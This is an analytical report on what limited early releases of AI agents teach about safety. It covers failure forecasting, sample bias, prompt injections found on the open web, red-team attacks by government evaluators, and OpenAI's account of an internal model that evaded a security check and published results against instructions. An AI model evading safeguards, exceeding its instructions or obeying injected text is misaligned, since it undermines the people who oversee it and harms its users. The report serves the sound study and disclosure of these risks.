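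Real use would also show whether the alarms are independent. The 13,704 screens would make about 274 tasks of 50 screens each. If the 46 alarms came five to a task, perhaps because something on one website kept setting off the monitor, they would have interrupted only about nine tasks, or 3%. Most users would never see a false alarm, while people who relied on that website would see them repeatedly. OpenAI published only the totals, but a few hundred subscribers using the websites they normally visit could have shown within days whether the alarms were clustered.

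Missed confirmations are also frequent enough to occur in a small release. Operator failed to ask for approval in about 8% of the test cases that called for it. At that rate, if 1,000 users each made one purchase, about 80 of them would not be asked first. The developer would still have to look for these cases in its records, because a user who wanted the item might not notice that Operator hadn't asked.

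Hundreds of people can notice a poor accent or ask Operator for a long report within the first week. This may help explain why the lessons OpenAI has published from its early users are mostly about the product.

### Forecasts of rare failures

A model can look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, pointed out. Their paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describes a way to learn more about rare failures from a small sample by asking the model the same thing many times.

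A model's answers vary, so a request it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for each request in a small set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with the probability. Among the riskiest requests, the score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the riskiest request in a much larger set would be to get a harmful answer.

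They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the single worst request, the method underestimated the danger in 34% of tests, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure the developer.

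The forecasts assume that later requests resemble the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues noted that data from a beta test can partly correct for differences between test requests and real ones, but not for changes over time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that slightly rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer even when the meaning stays the same. A small group of users who all write like programmers might therefore never use the phrasing that leads to one. The forecasts also cover only what the model does, so they can't predict whether a user will catch its mistake.

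### Reweighting a skewed group

A developer that knows how its early users differ from later ones can try to correct for the difference. The standard method is *reweighting*, which gives more weight to people in under-represented groups and less to those in over-represented groups.

Suppose a preview has 900 experienced users and 100 beginners. Nine of the experienced users (1%) and five of the beginners (5%) have an accident, so the overall rate is 1.4%. The developer expects 70% of later users to be beginners, so it counts each beginner as seven people and each experienced user as a third of a person. The corrected rate is 3.8% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1%), almost three times the original.

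The corrected figure depends largely on five accidents among only 100 beginners. Their true accident rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the rate for the later audience could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. Reweighting has removed a known bias but made the estimate much less certain.

If the preview had no beginners, the method would fail, because each group's weight is its share of the later audience divided by its share of the preview, and beginners' share of the preview would be zero. Paid previews have the same problem with free users, who make up about 92% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If 0.1% of subscribers had an accident and free users were ten times as likely to have one, the overall rate would be about 0.9%. If free users were no more likely than subscribers to have one, it would be 0.1%. A preview limited to subscribers would produce the same data in both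 cases.

Developers can get around this only by assuming that free users behave like subscribers with similar traits, such as age, country and experience. That assumption may be reasonable for false alarms, which depend mainly on the website. It is much less safe for emotional dependence or for mistakes that users have to catch, because people who choose to pay may differ in ways the developer doesn't record.

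Medical researchers call a related problem *volunteer bias*, which occurs when the people who volunteer for a study differ from others in ways that affect the outcome. For example, Hammad and colleagues note that people who are unusually health-conscious, or whose earlier treatments have failed, may be more likely to join. Random assignment within the study makes the comparison between treated and untreated volunteers fair, but the result may still not apply to people who would never have volunteered. If OpenAI had chosen its voice alpha users at random from Plus subscribers, it could have measured the feature's effect on subscribers, but not on free users.

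### Heavy-user bias

Short tests can distort results even when a company chooses the users at random. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with users who keep the old one. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines *heavy-user bias* as the error that occurs because frequent users are more likely than infrequent ones to appear in such a test.

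In one example, a website has 100 heavy users who visit every day and 100 light users who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include all the heavy users and about 50 light users, so heavy users would make up about two-thirds of the test but only half of the website's users.

When many people use a product very rarely, lengthening the test reduces the bias only slowly. Wang and colleagues proved that in this case doubling the length only roughly halves the bias. Someone who would use a browser agent on about one day a month has only an even chance of using it in three weeks, the time Anthropic's pilot stayed at 1,000 people.

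Wang and colleagues also proposed a correction. They recalculate the result with each day left out in turn, see how much it changes when the test is a day shorter, and use that to estimate what a very long test would find. In simulations of a 14-day test, this removed about 90% of the bias, or about two-thirds when the new feature's effect was stronger at first and wore off with use.

This works for people who use the product rarely, because some of them do appear in the test. Wang and colleagues noted that a user with no chance of turning up will never be in the sample. Free users have no chance of appearing in a preview for subscribers, however long it lasts. Paid previews are skewed towards heavy users for two reasons: the price puts off people who would use the feature only occasionally, and a short test misses some of the occasional users who did pay. An accident rate per request from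 such a preview would therefore mostly describe its most active users.

### Attackers respond to scale

All of these calculations assume that the rate of harm stays the same as the product gains users. That is reasonable for an error such as misreading a price, which doesn't become more likely with more users. But attackers choose when to act, and a larger audience gives them more reason to attack.

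Suppose an attacker plants a prompt injection on a web page that one in 10,000 users of a browser agent opens each month, and the injection fools the agent 1% of the time. With 1,000 users, the attacker could expect one victim about every 83 years. With 100 million, the attacker could expect about 100 a month. The attack takes the same work in both cases, so almost nobody who wants money would target the smaller group.

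If none of 1,000 testers encountered an attack in three weeks, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the attack rate only for those three weeks and that level of interest from attackers. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because the adversaries in their misuse tests did not adapt to the model. When OpenAI launched Operator, it warned that attackers would probably invent new prompt injections and jailbreaks.

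Even small products attract some attacks. Security researchers benefit from finding a flaw however few people it affects, which is why one paid $200 to attack Operator. An attacker might also want to reach a particular subscriber, such as an engineer with access to a company's code. An instruction on a web page can target any AI that reads it, so a small product may run into attacks meant for a larger one. The attacks a product faces therefore depend on how many people use AI agents overall, as well as how many use that product.

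Attacks of this kind have started to appear on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected in October 2025. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

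Few of these injected instructions tried to steal from anyone. Khodayari and colleagues found more in two databases of internet servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt the AI, usually by making it produce nonsense. Thousands more came from website owners trying to identify AI systems or stop them from copying their content, and about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or confidential instructions from the AI. In tests on 13 models, the small open models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs and the closed commercial models in 0.6%. The models only had to summarise a page, so these rates don't measure how often an agent that can send email or spend money would obey.

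At such low rates, a small pilot would probably see few or no incidents even if the agent were easy to fool. If each of the 30,000 tasks in the earlier example involved ten web pages, the testers' agents would read 300,000 pages. At the rates in the archive, they would encounter two or three injections of any kind, and the chance that even one was an attempt at data theft would be about one in 400. But people don't visit pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular websites, but elevated rates on shopping sites and job listings, even some of the higher-ranked ones, and people do send agents to those.

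The number of malicious injections seems to be growing. Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate the number would triple in a year, but one three-month change is weak evidence of a trend, and Google didn't publish the counts. Most of what it found was unsophisticated, and it saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint published its own evidence of live injections in the same week.

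Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated. It reasoned that more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and that attackers can now use AI agents to lower their costs. Its data fit this explanation but can't confirm it. The count might also have risen because more website owners were experimenting. A case from the security company Palo Alto Networks is more clearly motivated by money. In March 2026, its research group, Unit 42, reported the first attempt it had seen to use hidden instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

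The archive searches probably missed many of the attacks that matter most to agent users. Khodayari and colleagues called their count a lower bound because they could find only explicit injections on public pages. A malicious website can also show its instructions only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the archive. Google's search left out most social media, and neither search covered private email, which agents read.

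## Which kind of first release would teach more, and could outsiders check it?

To learn how free users will get on with an agent, a developer has to give early access to different people, not just more paying subscribers. It could start with its own staff, outside evaluators, people with a particular need for the feature, or a sample that resembles the eventual audience. OpenAI has tried staff, evaluators and a group of blind users, and ordinary software companies know a good deal about testing on volunteers and samples.

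Paying subscribers are the cheapest of these groups to test with, because their fees help cover the cost of the test. They use the product on their own accounts, often enough to expose common faults, and they show what people want from it, as Operator's users did when they gave it research tasks. But a subscriber-only release leaves out free users and most minors, and it makes subscribers pay for the agent's mistakes, as the reporter did for the unwanted eggs.

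### Staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a first release limited to some of the company's employees. They used a model built to work on one problem for hours or days, and OpenAI monitored what it did. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't revealed. Previous models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier that OpenAI had set, but this one often kept looking for a way through. In one case it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company, and in another it evaded a security check.

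OpenAI paused internal use and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions, which models tended to forget over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that evaluates the whole session, because steps that each looked harmless could together lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the model until the user decides whether it should continue. Anthropic's monitoring of computer use is based on similar reasoning.

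OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

This is the clearest published example of a developer learning about safety from a first release, because OpenAI described the failure, the pause, the changes and the retest. The evidence that the changes worked is weaker. OpenAI retested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them, and didn't say what share they caught. It also didn't publish how many employees took part, how much they used the model, or how many incidents occurred, so outsiders can't tell how much use the several weeks without a serious evasion covered.

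In a staff-only release, employees can recognise strange behaviour and know whom to tell, and their employer can withdraw the model at once. But employees are a poor guide to how customers will behave, because none are children, they rarely struggle to word a request as beginners do, and anyone who used the tool for spam would risk their job. Such a release can show developers what a model does on its own, but little about how strangers will misuse it or fail to supervise it.

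An internal release doesn't keep all the harm inside the company either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but outsiders had already seen them and used the method in their own work. Employees also work close to a company's code and credentials, so an agent that gets past a barrier there may reach more than it could on a customer's computer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that internal testing becomes riskier as models become more capable.

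### Outside evaluators

Two government institutes tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, and the main account of their work is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. When the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, the sequence worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

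A preview would probably not have revealed these flaws, because the attack took specialists in both conventional hacking and AI. Evaluators attack a product as if it already had a large audience, so they make up for the attackers that a small release doesn't attract. But they help the first customers only if they finish before the launch. OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI found the flaws in the version that subscribers were already using.

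From May 2025, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and in GPT-5, which came out that August. OpenAI gave it access that no customer gets, including prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without some of its protections, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again.

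AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about gaps in the product's configuration that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a *universal jailbreak* (one method that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden requests) took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary attacker.

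Privileged access helps evaluators find flaws quickly, but it makes the number they find a poor guide to how often real attackers would succeed. Evaluators also can't show how often ordinary people are harmed. Evaluators are doing a job, so they don't grow attached to a voice over several months or leave an agent alone with a saved credit card.

Outside tests take a lot of work, too. OpenAI built custom versions of its systems for AISI and shared confidential information, and its other tests of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. Outside tests can also cause incidents. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a mistake in one evaluator's setup had let models reach the public internet during a test, although the models had been told they had no access.

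Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the two companies had made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work, but it referred readers to the companies for the details, as did the British AI Security Institute. The 50% success rate and the dozen reports therefore come from OpenAI alone. Still, both public bodies knew the facts and would presumably have objected to a serious error in an account they recommended.

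### People with a particular need

OpenAI had run a different kind of early release two years earlier, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, used it to build Be My AI, which describes users' phone photos. From March to early August 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the tool. By September it had 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, about one and a half each. Be My Eyes made the tool free to its blind and low-vision users, so none of them were excluded by price.

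The testers reported that the model made basic errors and stated them confidently. It told one tester about an item that wasn't on the menu. An error like this does more harm to someone who can't check it, since a blind person might order the dish. A group of sighted subscribers would have spotted the error by looking at the menu and might have dismissed it as trivial.

The testers also wanted one of OpenAI's restrictions relaxed. OpenAI was wary of letting the model analyse faces, because of privacy law and the risk of bias, and had trained it to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone in a photo. The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves, information a sighted person could get by looking. OpenAI began designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone. Red teamers, who look for missing refusals, would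 probably not have raised this need.

The card's weakness is that it reports errors becoming noticeably less frequent and less severe during the test without giving their rates before or after. By the rule of three, if none of 200 testers had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as 1.5%. The same result among 16,000 testers would have lowered that limit to about 0.02%.

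Be My Eyes told testers not to rely on Be My AI for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street. The warning was sensible, but like Anthropic's advice to its browser testers, it kept testers away from the situations where an error would do the most damage. In a pilot like this, people who already depend on help also take the first risks. They get the first benefits too, and Be My AI's testers could switch to a human volunteer at any time.

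People with a particular need can't represent all users, and OpenAI didn't rely on them alone. It also gave GPT-4V to more than 1,000 testers in a three-month developer alpha and examined a sample of the traffic from July and August. It looked for attempts to identify people, get medical advice, or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general description or explanation of an image. When OpenAI looked more closely, it found requests about diagnoses, treatments and medication. It used the results to refine its tests and safeguards.

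OpenAI published all of this in a section on what it had learned from early access. It published no equivalent for the voice alpha.

### Random and quota samples

Software companies have released unfinished versions to volunteers for decades. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) describes how Google offers Chrome in developer, beta and stable versions. Companies also commonly release an update to a small random share of users and increase that share if nothing breaks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported choosing first users at random for its voice or agent releases.

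The best evidence on how volunteers differ from ordinary users comes from the security company ESET, which lets anyone download its beta software. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018) compared 77,028 devices running the beta with 499,142 running the finished product for Windows. The hardware was much the same, and only 52 of the standard users had a combination of processor, memory and operating system that no beta tester had.

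The people differed more. Beta testers were about three years younger on average, more often male, and more likely to be IT technicians. The biggest difference was in where they lived. Iran had 16.2% of the standard users but 3.0% of the beta testers, and the United States had 10.1% of the standard users but 2.0% of the beta testers. Mexico supplied more beta testers than any other country, but wasn't among the fifteen countries with the most standard users. ESET's beta was free, which may help explain why its testers didn't skew towards rich countries as the users of Perplexity's agent did. The data on age and skill are less reliable than the rest, because only about 5% of people answered the questionnaire, which was in English.

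ESET had so many beta testers that when Stavova and colleagues sorted users into 42 combinations of age, sex and education, only two were missing from the beta, both of them groups of women in their seventies. A developer with such broad coverage can correct the proportions by reweighting, but a preview with 1,000 users will have far more gaps, which reweighting can't fill. Stavova and colleagues mention a company that tested its software at a single site in the 1990s and adapted it so closely to that customer that it couldn't sell it to other institutions.

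With a random sample, early access wouldn't depend on paying. Of 1,000 people drawn at random from ChatGPT's weekly users, about 920 wouldn't be paying. Some of those invited would decline, so the people who accepted would still be volunteers to some extent, and the developer would have to report how many declined. The sample would also include very few people from small groups. If 0.2% of users speak a certain language, about two of the 1,000 would.

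A *quota sample* addresses this by reserving places for particular groups. If 300 of the 1,000 places went to people over 70 and none were harmed, the upper limit on that group's rate of harm would be about 1%, compared with 6% if only 50 took part. The developer would then have to reweight the results to get an overall rate, and would still miss any group it hadn't thought of.

Releasing a feature to a random or quota sample costs the developer more than releasing it to subscribers, because the developer pays for the computing and probably for support in more languages. It also exposes people to a risky feature they never asked for, and some of them will be bad at supervising it. They would need a clear explanation and a free choice, and minors would also need a parent's consent. Such a sample would be hard to justify before staff and evaluators had found the worst faults.

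After a paid preview, a developer would probably learn more about the general release from a few hundred free users chosen by quota than from 10,000 more subscribers. The free users would provide the first evidence about most of the later audience, whereas more subscribers would make estimates more precise only for people like them. Extra subscribers would be better only for finding rare faults that anyone could trigger.

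### What a reader would need to check a claim of learning

Whichever group goes first, a developer can announce that it learned a great deal, and outsiders usually have no means of telling whether it did. With five pieces of information, they could judge for themselves:

1. **The size of the group.** This means the number of people who used the feature and how much they used it, as well as the number who had access. Without it, "no serious incidents" could mean almost anything.
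2. **The selection rule.** Readers need to know who could join, who chose among them, and on what basis, so that they can work out who was missing.
3. **Incident counts with denominators.** Five unapproved purchases would be alarming among 100 purchases and much less so among 100,000. The developer should also explain how it looked for incidents, since it may have missed those that nobody reported.
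4. **Conditions for widening access, fixed in advance.** Otherwise a company can decide afterwards that whatever it found was good enough. A usable condition might be no unapproved purchase in at least 3,000 purchases, which would put the rate below about one in 1,000.
5. **A report afterwards.** It should describe what went wrong, what the developer changed as a result, and whether the change worked.

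AISI reported the number of test runs as well as the number of unauthorized actions, so outsiders can estimate how often runs were affected. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. That is about 8% of runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. AISI also published the test conditions, which included open internet access and disabled safeguards, so readers can tell that 8% is not the rate among customers.

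The table applies the list to four of the releases.

| Release | Group size | Selection rule | Incident counts with denominators | Conditions for widening, fixed in advance | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode alpha | Not published | Plus subscribers, but not how OpenAI picked them | None | OpenAI's standards for safety and reliability, without a threshold | One sentence, about accents and smoother conversation |
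| Computer-use beta | Not published | Published: any developer on the API or two cloud services | None, only "limited instances" of spam | None published | Published after four months: how Anthropic monitored users and what it found |
| Operator | Not published | Published: any Pro subscriber in the United States | None from the preview | OpenAI's confidence in its safety and usability, without a threshold | No separate report, but one main lesson when ChatGPT agent came out |
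| Claude for Chrome | Published: 1,000, then 10,000 | Partly published: Max subscribers from a waitlist, without sensitive setups | None from users, only attack success rates from Anthropic's tests | An attack success rate "much closer to zero", without a figure | Partly published: new test results, with little about what testers met |

No release meets more than two of the five conditions in full, and none has an incident count from its users. OpenAI presented the safeguards in ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, as an expansion of the "robust controls" from Operator's preview. That was an obvious place to give an incident count, but OpenAI didn't report how often those controls had worked for subscribers.

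Companies could easily fill some of the gaps. Publishing the size of an early group and the rule for choosing it would not help an attacker, and OpenAI published the size of the Be My Eyes pilot in 2023. Conditions for widening a release are harder to write. A threshold means little unless the company also commits to a specific test, because results can differ widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did far worse on Anthropic's later browser test than on an earlier one. A company might also choose an easy test to be sure of passing.

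Publishing incident counts is also commercially risky. Willison could call Anthropic's attack success rate catastrophic only because the company had published it. If only one company discloses its failures, it may look more dangerous than companies that hide theirs, so voluntary reporting will probably stay patchy.

### Disclosure across the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the more open developers. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, including guardrails, isolation from other systems, safety tests and outside testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing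 for 23 agents. Only four agents had their own system card, although developers had published capability scores for nine.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Agents for business workflows | 13 | 66% |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The index records what developers have published, so a developer with an empty field may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test the agents themselves, so a full field doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

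In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) similarly found ample information about what agents could do but limited information about safety. The second edition used different criteria and covered fewer agents, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure improved.

Staufer and colleagues included only products that the public could use, which is reasonable for a catalogue of deployed agents. But it means their index omits limited pre-releases, the stage at which developers say they are learning about safety. Staufer and colleagues also found no safety tests specific to Comet, Perplexity's browser, and no testing by third parties, yet Perplexity has published the best data on how early and later users of an agent differ. OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety tests for their agents but no such comparison, so nobody can combine the two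 kinds of evidence for any one product.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which partly addresses these questions, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They can also show this in other ways. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on safety. That part covers only the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to come from about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

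Under the Code, companies must take safety measures that suit the way they release a model. Staged access is only one example; another is filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Staged access can mean limiting API access to vetted users, or widening access gradually according to what monitoring reveals. A company that signs the Code may therefore still release a model to everyone at once if its other measures are good enough. The Code has no rules on how many people should get access first or how a company should choose them, but companies must decide in advance when they will run further tests, and they may tie these tests to the number of users.

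Companies that sign must monitor their models after release. They can choose their methods, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records. A company that builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, must monitor the model as part of that product.

Companies must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A report must include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as the number of near misses. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring incident counts, but it doesn't require a denominator.

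Most of the incidents in the four releases would fall below these thresholds. For example, an unapproved $31 grocery order isn't serious harm to property. The Code covers *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Every company must consider four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Emotional dependence on a voice isn't one of the four, although companies should take public mental health into account when they look for other risks.

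Companies send detailed reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore check a company's claim to have learned from its first users, but most readers would have to trust it.

Independent evaluators have stronger rights. Unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, companies must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They may delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days only in rare cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk. An evaluator that found weaknesses like those in OpenAI's biological safeguards could then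 publish its own figures. In 2025, readers could get such figures only from OpenAI.
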